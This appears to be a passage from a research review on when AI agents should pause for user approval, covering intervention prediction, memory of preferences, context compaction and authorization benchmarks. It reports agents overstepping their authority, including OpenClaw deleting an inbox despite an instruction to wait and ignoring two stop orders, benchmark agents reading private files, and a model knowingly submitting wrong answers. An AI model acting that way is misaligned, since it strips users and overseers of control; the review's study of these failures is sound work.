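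Flemings and Annavaram kept all four answers when they reused Wu and colleagues' data. They gave language models each person's demographics, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, but no past decisions. The model that did best across their five datasets chose the right answer 42.7% of the time when given only the experience and attitudes. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone was right 54% of the time, although this rule had the advantage of being based on those same people's answers. Neither study tested whether a person's past decisions can predict "ask me next time".

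People could instead set the "ask" rules themselves. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), with 113 people who had no professional software background. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, and a language model sorted the agent's actions into those kinds. Everyone supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had requested. The group with its own rules let through more of those seven than people who approved each action separately or left the review to a model. Many of these actions got through because people approved them when asked, so making the agent ask does not guarantee a careful answer. Rules also need correcting, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 proposed systems, found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had given.

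A predictor could keep "ask" as an answer by estimating a probability for each of the four options. The chance that the person would want the agent to stop is then 1 minus the probability of "always share". Suppose the estimates for one of Maya's requests are 0.5 for "always share", 0.4 for "yes, but ask me next time" and 0.05 for each kind of no. A yes-or-no model would give yes a probability of 0.9, and the agent would share the data. With the four-way model, the chance that Maya would want the agent to stop is 0.5, well above the threshold of 0.1 in the earlier example, so the agent would ask. Wu and colleagues have released their data with all four answers, so another team could test such a model without running a new survey.

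## Predicting when a person will step in

Wu and colleagues' participants answered questions about an imaginary assistant. People watching a real agent can stop it when it is about to do something they don't want. An agent that could predict when they would step in could stop by itself. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, collected a record of these interventions, called CowCorpus, and trained models to predict them.

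### Twenty people, four hundred tasks

The participants used a browser extension that Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) describe in *CowPilot*. Its agent, which ran on GPT-4o in this study, highlights the button or field it is about to use and explains why. It waits for up to five seconds, then acts unless the person objects. The person can pause it, do some steps by hand and let it resume.

Each of the 20 participants did 20 tasks. Ten were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten themselves. CowPilot logged every action, who took it and when. On the standard tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. On the tasks people chose, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, about three times what these averages imply.)

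Participants could try a task up to three times and submit the attempt they preferred, so the corpus may leave out some of the worst runs. Participants also had little to hesitate over. About 58% of the tasks they chose were searches for information, and about 10% were shopping and bookings, writing posts or emails, or scheduling.

### Why people stepped in

Participants often stepped in to correct a mistake, such as when the agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or kept repeating a useless action. In one case it picked a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.

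They also stepped in over preferences. Sometimes the agent had ignored a preference they had stated, such as a limit of $100 for a pair of shoes. At other times they had not stated it, and mentioned a brand of toothpaste, for example, only after seeing the agent choose a different one. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same in professional designers, who discovered new preferences while they watched an agent build their layouts.

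Some people took over when a page was too difficult for the agent, such as one that had a captcha or drop-down menu or had not loaded properly. Others took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they could not undo.

Only the last of these reasons looks much like hesitation, and even in that case people may have distrusted the agent rather than doubted the action. Someone who corrects a wrong click would not have hesitated over the right one, and someone with a favourite toothpaste would have put it in the basket without thinking. The researchers list these reasons but do not count how often each occurred.

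### Four styles

The researchers described each participant with four numbers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and Maya does steps 4 and 5 before handing control back. Her frequency is 0.1, because she stepped in once in ten steps, and her intensity is 0.25, because she took two steps to the agent's eight. The other two numbers are the average position of her steps, which is 45% of the way through the task, and how often she handed control back, which is every time.

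A standard method called k-means then sorted the participants into four groups. It places four centres among the data points, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

| Style | When they stepped in | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | Let the agent finish |
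| Takeover | Seldom, and late in the task | Usually kept control |
| Hands-on | Often, for many steps | Sometimes handed control back |
| Collaborative | Selectively, for a few steps | Nearly always handed control back |

Researchers choose how many groups the method produces, and with 20 people in four groups, each group averages five. The styles are therefore a convenient summary rather than evidence that people come in four types. The team's descriptions of the Collaborative group also conflict. Its members intervene earlier in the task according to the paper, but later according to the public notes that accompany the CowCorpus models.

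A style also leaves out the situations in which a person steps in. If Maya stops her agent before every family message and Tom stops his before every work email, they could score the same on all four measures.

### Ask or continue

At each step, the model receives the history of the task, the current page (as a screenshot and as a text outline of its elements) and the action the agent proposes. It answers "ask the user" or "continue". The quantity it learns is

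P(the person steps in | history, current page, proposed action)

Unlike q_u(x), this has no subscript for the person. The general version is a pooled model, although the history includes anything the person has already done in the same task.

The researchers trained two open models, Gemma 27B and the smaller LLaVA 8B, on 1,247 steps and tested them on another 251. They kept all the steps of a task in the same set, but the same people and standard tasks could appear in both sets, so the test does not show how well the models would work for someone new. They also left out the Hands-off group because it had no interventions to predict, although an agent would still have to serve these people, for whom every question is unnecessary.

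People intervened at about one in eight steps across the full dataset, and at 37 of the 251 test steps (about one in seven).

### The Perfect Timing Score

A model that asks one step too early is less wrong than one that asks five steps too early, but ordinary accuracy treats both as errors. The researchers therefore designed a Perfect Timing Score. For each real intervention, it is

σ(hit − 0.2 × Σ d²) / σ(1)

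"Hit" is 1 if the model asks at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise. Each d is the number of steps between an earlier, needless question and the real intervention. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and dividing by σ(1) makes a perfect prediction score 1.

Suppose Maya steps in at step 6.

| The model asks at | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 6 | σ(1) / σ(1) | 1.00 |
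| Steps 5 and 6 | σ(1 − 0.2 × 1) / σ(1) | 0.94 |
| Steps 2 and 6 | σ(1 − 0.2 × 16) / σ(1) | 0.14 |
| Step 5 only | σ(0 − 0.2 × 1) / σ(1) | 0.62 |
| No step | σ(0) / σ(1) | 0.68 |

In the last row, the printed formula gives a model that never asks a score of 0.68, which is higher than the score for a model that asks one step early. But the paper reports a score of 0 for never asking, so the researchers must have applied another rule that the formula omits.

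The score also covers only questions that come before a real intervention, so a model could ask needless questions throughout every task in which the person never stepped in, and its score would not change.

### Caught interventions and false alarms

The next table gives the main results. The numbers of caught interventions and needless questions are calculated from the paper's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's questions that coincide with an intervention, recall is the share of interventions it catches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

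| Method | Caught, of 37 | Needless questions | Step accuracy | F1 on interventions | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 0.147 | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 0.741 | 0.198 | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 0.681 | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 0.681 | 0.286 | 0.262 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 0.641 | 0.318 | 0.243 |
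| Gemma 27B, untuned | 34 | about 188 | 0.239 | 0.264 | 0.187 |
| LLaVA 8B, tuned | 8 | 9 | 0.817 | 0.296 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 27B, tuned | 8 | 8 | 0.853 | 0.302 | 0.303 |

The paper's headline result is a 61.4% to 63.4% improvement in prediction accuracy. These figures are percentage-point gains in step accuracy over the same models before tuning. Gemma, for example, gained 61.4 points, rising from 0.239 to 0.853. But untuned Gemma asked at almost every step, and a program that never asked would have scored 0.853 too, because the tuned model's eight correct questions and eight needless ones cancel out.

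After tuning, half of Gemma's questions coincided with a real intervention, compared with about a fifth for the general-purpose models. It achieved this by asking rarely, and it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no tuning but was given two worked examples and time to reason, caught 21 and had a higher F1.

Gemma's lead over Claude 4 Sonnet in the timing score, 0.303 to 0.293, means little because there were only 37 interventions, and one more or one fewer correct prediction could reverse it. When the researchers let Claude reason before answering, its timing score fell from 0.293 to 0.164, even though it caught only two fewer interventions (10 instead of 12). They suggest that reasoning makes models hesitant because people step in by intuition, but with so few cases, chance is an equally good explanation. The general-purpose models in the comparison date from 2025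 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The tuned model's usefulness depends on how much worse a missed intervention is than a needless question. At the nine-to-one ratio used in the earlier examples, its 8 needless questions and 29 missed interventions give a total penalty of 8 + 29 × 9 = 269, compared with 214 for asking at every step. The model beats both simple rules only if a miss is between one and about seven times as bad as a needless question. A lower threshold for asking might widen that range, but the researchers tested only the model's own choice between "ask" and "continue".

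A miss does little harm while the person is watching, because she can still stop the agent herself. But *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that people often leave AI tools running in the background and return long after the tool has finished or got stuck.

### A model for each style

The researchers then trained the LLaVA model further on each group separately. The table shows the timing scores, with the training and test groups labelled as in the paper. The labels are swapped on the model card, but that would make the Hands-on model the best for every group, which contradicts the paper.

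| Tested on | Collaborative model | Hands-on model | Takeover model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative people | 0.187 | 0.130 | 0.058 |
| Hands-on people | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.468 |
| Takeover people | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.009 |

Two of the three groups were best predicted by their own model. The exception was the Takeover group, whose model had only 11 interventions in 131 steps to learn from, compared with 37 in 296 for the Hands-on group. The researchers conclude that someone who gives little feedback could use a model trained on people who step in often. That may be sensible, but scores of 0.027 and 0.009 do not support it, because neither model could predict when people in the Takeover group would step in.

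The group a model was tested on mattered more than the group it was trained on. All three models did far better on Hands-on people than on the others. The gains from matching the style are also very uncertain, because there were only 37 test interventions across the three groups.

### A live test

PlowPilot is CowPilot with the prediction added. It asks for the person's input when the model predicts she will step in, rather than relying on her to watch every step. The researchers invited the original 20 participants back, but only four came, so they recruited 12 new people. They then compared the ratings these 16 people gave PlowPilot with the ratings the original 20 had given CowPilot. PlowPilot's average rating was 36.8% higher across six questions on topics such as control, effort and speed. For example, agreement that the agent saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

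Most of the people who rated PlowPilot had never rated CowPilot, so the increase may partly reflect who took part. The four who returned may have been those who liked the first version. The researchers found no clear difference between newcomers' and returners' ratings, but with four returners the test could detect only a large difference. The newcomers also had no record that could place them in a style group, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose a model for them.

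Even if the improvement is real, it could have come from PlowPilot asking at the right moments or from people liking not having to watch. Comparing PlowPilot with a version that asked equally often but at random moments would separate these explanations. Without that comparison, the result is encouraging for the design as a whole but only weak evidence that the predictions helped.

### Errors mixed with hesitation

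Suppose Maya watches her agent take 100 steps and stops it 14 times, ten times because it has clicked the wrong thing and four times because she wants to think. She would have stopped to think at three other steps, but she was looking at her phone. A model trained on this record treats all 14 steps as places to stop, though only four of them (29%) involve hesitation. It also treats three of the seven steps where she would have wanted to think as steps where she was happy to go ahead.

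People may stay silent even when they are paying attention. In Son and colleagues' first study, the agent sometimes misread or reverted changes that designers made while it worked, which discouraged them from stepping in again. An agent that took their silence for approval would have concluded that they had become more satisfied.

Interventions over errors also go out of date as agents improve. A more capable agent than the one in CowCorpus would make fewer mistakes with drop-down menus, but a predictor trained on the old record would still make it ask for help with them. Maya would want to see messages to her sister even if the agent improved.

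Some of these interventions may not have been necessary. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and Chen, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made on websites and computers and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. A person who takes over at the first wrong click may save herself a few seconds of waiting, but her action is poor evidence that the agent should have consulted her.

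Logs like CowCorpus make it possible to roughly separate hesitation from correction. If Maya stops the agent, waits, and then takes the step it had proposed, she probably hesitated. If she immediately clicks something else, she was probably correcting it. It would be more reliable to ask her after each intervention whether the action was wrong or whether she wanted to decide for herself. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues asked participants about their reasons after the tasks, but trained the models to predict all interventions without distinguishing between those reasons.

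### Pausing where there is a choice

People cannot step in over a choice they do not know about. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, gave four blind or partially sighted people an agent for a week and studied the 484 tasks it reported as complete. In 182 of them, the agent made a choice that the request had left open, without asking. For example, one person wanted the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price. Interviews about a sample of tasks showed that in 95% of such cases, participants had not realised they had a choice, so these cases would not appear as problems in a log of their interventions.

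Morae is an agent that looks for these choices itself. At every step, its language model writes and answers questions about the task, such as whether several options fit the request or whether the user has left out something that matters. If an answer is yes, Morae checks whether it has enough detail for the user to choose, gathers more if necessary, then pauses and presents the options in a form. It also completes certain steps before it asks. With the sparkling water, it has to sort the products by price first to know which ones to offer.

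Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which contained an open choice. It caught 69.8% of the choices, and 59.7% of its pauses came at the right step. The figures for OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent of the time, were 59.1% and 58.7%. Morae's extra pauses hurt it on tasks without an open choice, where it succeeded 44.8% of the time, compared with 55.5% for Operator. The pausing results look much better than those from CowCorpus, but the test was easier in one respect, because half of the tasks needed a pause, compared with one in seven of the steps in CowCorpus.

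In another study, ten blind or partially sighted people used Morae, Operator and the basic agent from the field study. All ten preferred Morae. With Morae, they made an average of 4.03 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 2.98 with Operator and 1.92 with the basic agent. Tasks also took longer with Morae, averaging 129 seconds, compared with 87 with Operator and 56 with the basic agent, mainly because people were making decisions that the other agents had made for them.

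Morae separates choices from errors, which CowCorpus mixes together. Sidekick, which Chang and colleagues built, handles the errors by pausing an agent after more than eight failed actions in a row. But neither method is tailored to the individual user. Two annotators decided where Morae should have paused, and they labelled a choice as open whether or not the user cared about it. Morae would ask Tom which of the two lunch branches he wants, although he would take either. It might send Maya's message without a pause, because nothing in the request is ambiguous.

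The participants noticed that they differed in how often they wanted the agent to pause. One was comfortable letting it proceed but expected others to want more frequent pauses, and suggested a setting for this. Peng and colleagues propose scoring each step by how necessary a pause is and learning a threshold for each user and context. An agent could then learn from Tom's answers that he always accepts the first restaurant it offers, and stop asking him about lunch while still asking about flights.

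## From a learned preference to an actual pause

An agent that has learned to stop asking Tom about lunch must remember this next week, and remember that the preference doesn't cover flights. It must also remember when a principal wants it to pause. Suppose Maya objects when her agent texts her sister without showing her the message, and from then on she wants to check messages to family. The agent has to learn this preference from her reaction, recall it when it next writes to a relative, and stop before sending so that she can check the message.

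A failure at any of these stages leads to a missed pause. If the agent learns 80% of Maya's preferences, recalls 70% of those when they apply, and obeys 90% of the ones it recalls, it will pause only about half the times it should (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.50). These figures are invented, but several studies from 2026 measured some of these stages.

### Four months with a simulated user

Li and colleagues designed MemPABench, released in October 2026, to separate the three stages. Each of its four simulated users has 14 preferences, each with one setting for work and one for private life. The agent works for a user through 99 sessions covering four months of the user's life, and it has 83 tools for reading and changing mail, calendars, bookings and other records.

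In 94 of the sessions, the agent carries out a task, and a second language model, playing the user, reacts to how the agent did it. The user doesn't state preferences in advance. In one work session, the agent texted someone without asking, and the user replied that "anything going out to someone else needs to be run past me first". Most settings come up in three sessions, which gives the agent three chances to learn them.

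In the other five sessions, the user changes their mind. The researchers wrote these scenes beforehand so that every agent would encounter the same change. In one, the agent handles three errands in a single reply and a cheap flight doesn't get booked, so the user tells it to take one thing at a time from then on.

After the last session, the researchers tested each of the 28 settings three times in short new tasks. They also tested the five changing settings just before each change. During these tests, the agent had only what its memory system had kept from the old conversations. It had to name the setting it was following, so the researchers could tell a wrong choice from a right choice carried out badly.

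The researchers tested four language models with four kinds of memory. The simplest was a text file of notes that a model condenses from older conversations, and the agent reads the whole file every time. The other three kinds (a basic retrieval system and two more elaborate ones, Mem0 and MemOS) keep a larger store, search it, and show the agent up to ten of the closest matches. For comparison, they also ran the agents with no memory and with the correct setting in the prompt. The table shows averages over the four models.

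| Memory | Chose the right setting | Right in both work and private life | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Text file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Basic retrieval | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Correct setting supplied | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Ten of the preferences have two settings and four have three, so random choices would be right 45.2% of the time ((10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/3) / 14). An agent without memory did slightly better, and four months of experience didn't help when the agent had to search for it. The file added 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 15.6. The gain was nearly 20 points for one user and less than 5 for two of the others.

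### Why searching the past did not help

The retrieval systems convert each stored memory and each new message into a list of numbers, then return the memories whose numbers are most similar to the message's. This tends to find memories about the same subject. Suppose Maya writes, "Tell my sister I'll be late on Sunday." A search would probably return earlier messages about her sister, Sundays and lateness. Her complaint from last month, "You should have shown me that first," mentions none of these, so the search is likely to miss it.

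Li and colleagues found this pattern when they examined the agents' input just before each choice. The input contained a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 tests with the three retrieval systems, compared with 60 of 111 with the file. The searches mostly returned records of which tasks the agent had done, when and with whom.

The preference could have been missing because the system never stored it or because the search did not find it. The basic system keeps every message, so its search must have failed. For Mem0 and MemOS, the researchers checked two tests in detail and found the preference in the store both times. In one, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the agent. The basic system returned the reminder without the objection, and the agent then chose the setting that allows unprompted messages. Two tests are too few to show that storage never fails, but they are consistent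 with the larger count.

All three systems searched with the user's latest message. An agent could instead search with a question about the decision it is about to make, such as how Maya wants it to handle messages to relatives. This might find her complaint even if she made it about a different relative on a different day. Li and colleagues did not test this.

### A rule without its context

The file helped the agents keep up with changes of mind. They were right both before and after a change 25.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% without memory. But the file made them worse at keeping work and private life apart, which they did 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% without memory. The last two figures cover only preferences whose settings differed between work and private life, so an agent that used the same setting in both would score zero.

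In 26.9% of these pairs, agents with the file applied the setting from one context to the other. One user wanted topics handled one at a time in private life but grouped together at work. The file listed "one at a time" under a general heading and recorded a later correction from work as a minor exception. Three of the four models then followed the private rule at work in every test.

If Maya's agent made this mistake, it might write "check messages before sending" in its file and stop before every work email. Or it might learn from her work that messages can go out at once, and then text her sister without asking Maya. The note has to include where the preference applies, for example "show Maya messages to relatives, but send routine work messages without asking".

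Preferences about what an agent does, which include most forms of hesitation, were also harder to get right than preferences about how it writes. Agents chose the right writing style in 57% to 69% of tests, depending on the type of memory, but the right way to ask for information or handle several topics in 34% to 44%. Without memory, the models did worse than chance on preferences about actions, so their default behavior ran against what these users wanted.

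### Knowing the setting and following it

An agent with the correct setting in its prompt doesn't have to learn or recall it, but may still fail to follow it. The researchers counted a reply as successful if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for following the setting. When the agent had chosen correctly, 60% of replies succeeded for the five hardest settings, compared with 95% for the other 25. One agent chose to hide its reasoning but then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:".

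Asking for approval was not among the five hardest settings, but the agents had help with it. Li and colleagues built a layer of software, the IX Wrapper, between the agent and the user. If the agent chose a setting that required approval, the wrapper held the action until the user agreed. The wrapper had no information about which setting was right, so it could not correct a wrong choice. But after a right choice, the agent did not have to restrain itself, as it would without this software, when it would have to remember the rule and stop on its own.

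A language model inferred the users' settings from transcripts of the two sitcoms, *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, and the researchers checked the settings against the scenes the model cited. Of the 112 settings, 53 had strong support in the transcripts. The researchers chose 25 themselves because the evidence was weak or missing.

The simulated users were easier to learn from than most people because they were instructed to respond the first time the agent followed or broke a preference. Maya might say nothing about an unwanted text and just apologise to her sister. The searches failed because a complaint about an agent's behaviour often has little in common with the subject of the next task, a problem that depends less on who the users are.

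### An instruction to wait

Maya could skip the learning stage by telling her agent what she wants. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, did this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Pochampally and colleagues' students tried. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

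Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that Yue had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and not to act "until I tell you to". After the deletions began, she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, but it did not. When she later asked what had happened, the agent acknowledged her instruction and said it would add it to its memory as a permanent rule.

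Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where the same kind of instruction had worked. Her real inbox was much larger, which probably explains the difference. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session approaches that limit, the agent program replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue had given the instruction only in the chat, so the agent would lose it if the summary left it out.

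In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. Their agent could list, read and delete emails, but it was told to suggest deletions and not act until the user said so. After 100,000 tokens of text, the program summarised the session. The user then sent a short message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

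| Stage | Sessions with unauthorised deletions, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Before the summary | 0 |
| After the summary | 30 |
| After the summary, with the instruction repeated | 13 |

Of the 100 summaries, 25 kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted it (37%). The sessions were not all independent, because they came from 20 starting points with five versions of the final message, but the difference is large and strongly supports the view that summaries can cause failures like the one Yue described.

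Forgetting does not explain every deletion, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions where the user repeated the instruction to wait straight after the summary. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam. Such a summary gives the agent a goal that conflicts with the instruction to wait.

### What summaries leave out

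Wang and colleagues then tested 15 kinds of instruction that limit how an agent may do its task, such as a request to see each draft before it goes out. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. The rate depended heavily on the model and the type of conversation. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another. Summaries of shorter sessions kept more of the instructions, about 90% in one set of 10,000-token conversations.

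Larger models also lose such instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied long programming tasks with three rules, including a ban on using the internet. Leading models from 2026 had lost about one rule after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real programmers working with agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

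Salle and colleagues attribute the difference to where the information is stored. An agent can rediscover what it was building by reading its own files, but a rule the user gave in conversation exists only there. For the two models with the largest context windows, making the program summarise more often had little effect on task scores, so a developer who checked only whether the agent finished its work would not notice that the rules were disappearing.

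Maya's agent would be vulnerable in the same way. It can find her sister's address and the details of their father's care in her mail, but not her request to see the message first. To fix this, Wang and colleagues extract such instructions, store them separately and attach them to every summary. This preserved over 90% of the instructions, and the models then complied in 93% to 96% of tests. In most of these tests, a model had to choose between two actions, which is easier than remembering to stop during a long task.

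### Working out when to ask

Even a perfect memory cannot cover every situation, so an agent sometimes has to notice mid-task that it should ask someone. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (April 2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues tested this with 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions, each with three to five pieces of necessary information hidden. One database question, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", and the agent could get the definition only by asking.

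The researchers checked that models almost never succeeded without the missing information but usually did with it. They then gave the agents a tool for asking questions of a simulated person, played by a language model. It answered any question that targeted one of the gaps and called every other question irrelevant. The table shows how often each agent completed a task in at least one of three attempts, and what share of the gaps it asked about.

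| Model | Database, full information | Database, must decide when to ask | Database gaps found | Programming, full information | Programming, must decide when to ask | Programming gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
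| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

Across both kinds of task, agents succeeded 75–89% of the time with full information but 4–24% of the time when they had to decide whether to ask. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reached 29% and 27%.

The drop is so large partly because an agent has to find every gap. If a task has four gaps and the agent finds each with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, it will find all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Over three attempts, its chance of finding all four at least once is 34%, close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database questions. An agent could therefore ask most of the right questions and still fail most of the tasks. For a personal agent, the share of gaps found is more relevant, because one needed pause usually does not depend on another.

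Trinh and colleagues score the agents' questions with Ask-F1, an F1 measure that combines this share (the recall) with the share of questions that were relevant (the precision). An agent therefore cannot score well by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its score is 14.5%.

The agents failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked questions and built confidently on wrong assumptions. On the database questions, Gemini found more of the gaps but asked many broad or irrelevant questions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed a problem and carried on. Among its failures on database questions with the asking tool available, the researchers classified 20 as pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In eight of these, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. Eight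 cases are not many, but DelegationBench, another test of agents, also shows a gap between judging that a case calls for a pause and pausing.

Most gaps became visible only after the agent had started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database question but not examine the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that checks for reasons to pause only when it receives a request will therefore miss many of them. Maya might ask her agent to tidy up her unanswered mail, and it might not come across a message from her sister until it was halfway through.

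### Rewarding a good question

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. The reward had two parts:

- **For each question:** +0.3 if it targeted one of the gaps, and −0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated a question the agent had already resolved.
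- **At the end of the task:** the share of gaps that the agent had asked about.

These numbers imply a threshold for asking. Suppose a task has four gaps, and a question has a probability p of finding a new one. A useful question earns 0.3 at once and adds 0.25 to the final share, and a useless one costs 0.1. The expected reward for asking is

p × 0.55 − (1 − p) × 0.1

This is positive when p is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 0.15. The threshold has the same form as the cost rule for pausing, C_n / (C_n + C_m), with C_n = 0.1 for a needless question and C_m = 0.55 for a missed one. A developer could make the model ask more or less readily by changing these values.

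The researchers trained separate models on 120 database questions and 120 programming tasks, and tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. Training improved precision, recall and task success. Each model also asked better questions on the kind of task it had not been trained on, although these gains were smaller. The researchers conclude that the models learned a general ability to detect uncertainty they could not resolve alone.

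The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because both kinds of task are technical, use the same asking tool and always contain hidden gaps. The model could have learned that tasks in this format reward a few well-aimed questions. A test that included tasks with nothing missing would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

Each gap also has a single correct answer that anyone with the information could supply, which isn't true of Maya's wish to see a message before it goes out. A developer could reward an agent for stopping where Maya would hesitate instead of where information is missing, but this would require a record of her hesitations. The 120 training tasks contained roughly 450 gaps, and few people would correct a new agent that many times. It would be more practical to train one model to follow whatever preferences a person has, and to keep each person's preferences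 in its memory.

### When stopping counts as failure

Developers often judge agents by whether they complete a task, which can make a correct pause look like an error. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same 74 computer tasks in the words of different simulated users. The agents met 69% of the requirements on average when given the original instructions, but 44% when a simulated user made the request.

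Some of that loss came from agents stopping where the user had asked them to. Such stops made up 11.2% of all the cases in which a user's request lost points. In one task, a simulated older user wanted to hire someone on a freelancing site but asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before it sent anything. One agent prepared the offer and stopped. The automatic check marked the task as failed because no offer had gone out, but the user rated the result 5 out of 5. An agent trained to pass such checks would learn to send the offer without confirming the price.

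Asking more questions would not necessarily have helped either. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Requiring one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask a question was not enough to make up the loss.

### Acting beyond authority

A pause matters most when the agent is about to do something the person it acts for has not authorised. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents go ahead anyway. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and developed them into 286 tasks for AuthorizationBench, a benchmark they released in October 2026.

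Each task consists of the principal's instruction, a description of what counts as completing it, and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. In one task, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Posting on the forum from the principal's account is outside its authority. The test environment does not block the forbidden action, and the agent can always complete the task without it. The agent can also ask a simulated principal, who answers questions and refuses any proposal that exceeds the agent's authority but never volunteers what the limits are.

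The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. The rate was almost the same, 19.1%, among runs that completed the task, so success did not indicate that the agent had stayed within its instructions.

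The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and most everyday requests put less pressure on an agent, so the overall rate does not mean that an agent exceeds its authority in a fifth of everyday tasks. On the other hand, the count includes only actions on each task's list, so it misses any other overstepping. The five-minute limit on tasks also left less opportunity for a summary to drop an instruction.

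More reasoning did not help. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. One agent at high effort had to find a quarterly target in its workspace. It searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing.

The researchers also compared pairs of tasks that differed in one respect. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. They exceeded it more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when they received a malicious message meant to mislead them (17.6%). A guard that checks only for attacks or dangerous actions would miss many of these cases.

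Agents that consulted the principal before completing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the type of task. Asking may not have caused the difference, because some tasks may make an agent more likely both to ask and to be careful. Agents that asked could also still overstep, for example by asking about one thing and then doing another without permission.

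### Holding the action in software

In all of these tests except MemPABench, the language model had to stop itself. Li and colleagues' wrapper shows how code outside the model could stop it instead. A predictor could estimate q_u(x) for each action the agent proposes, and ordinary program code could hold the action whenever the estimate is above the threshold. The agent might still lose Maya's instruction in a summary, but the code would not let it send the message without her approval. A similar hold on deletions could have kept OpenClaw from emptying Yue's inbox even after it lost her instruction.

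An agent can hold some actions for approval and take the rest without asking. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent posted in a group chat on its user's behalf. People trusted the agent more, and felt more in control of their personal information, when it held only sensitive messages for approval than when it held every message.

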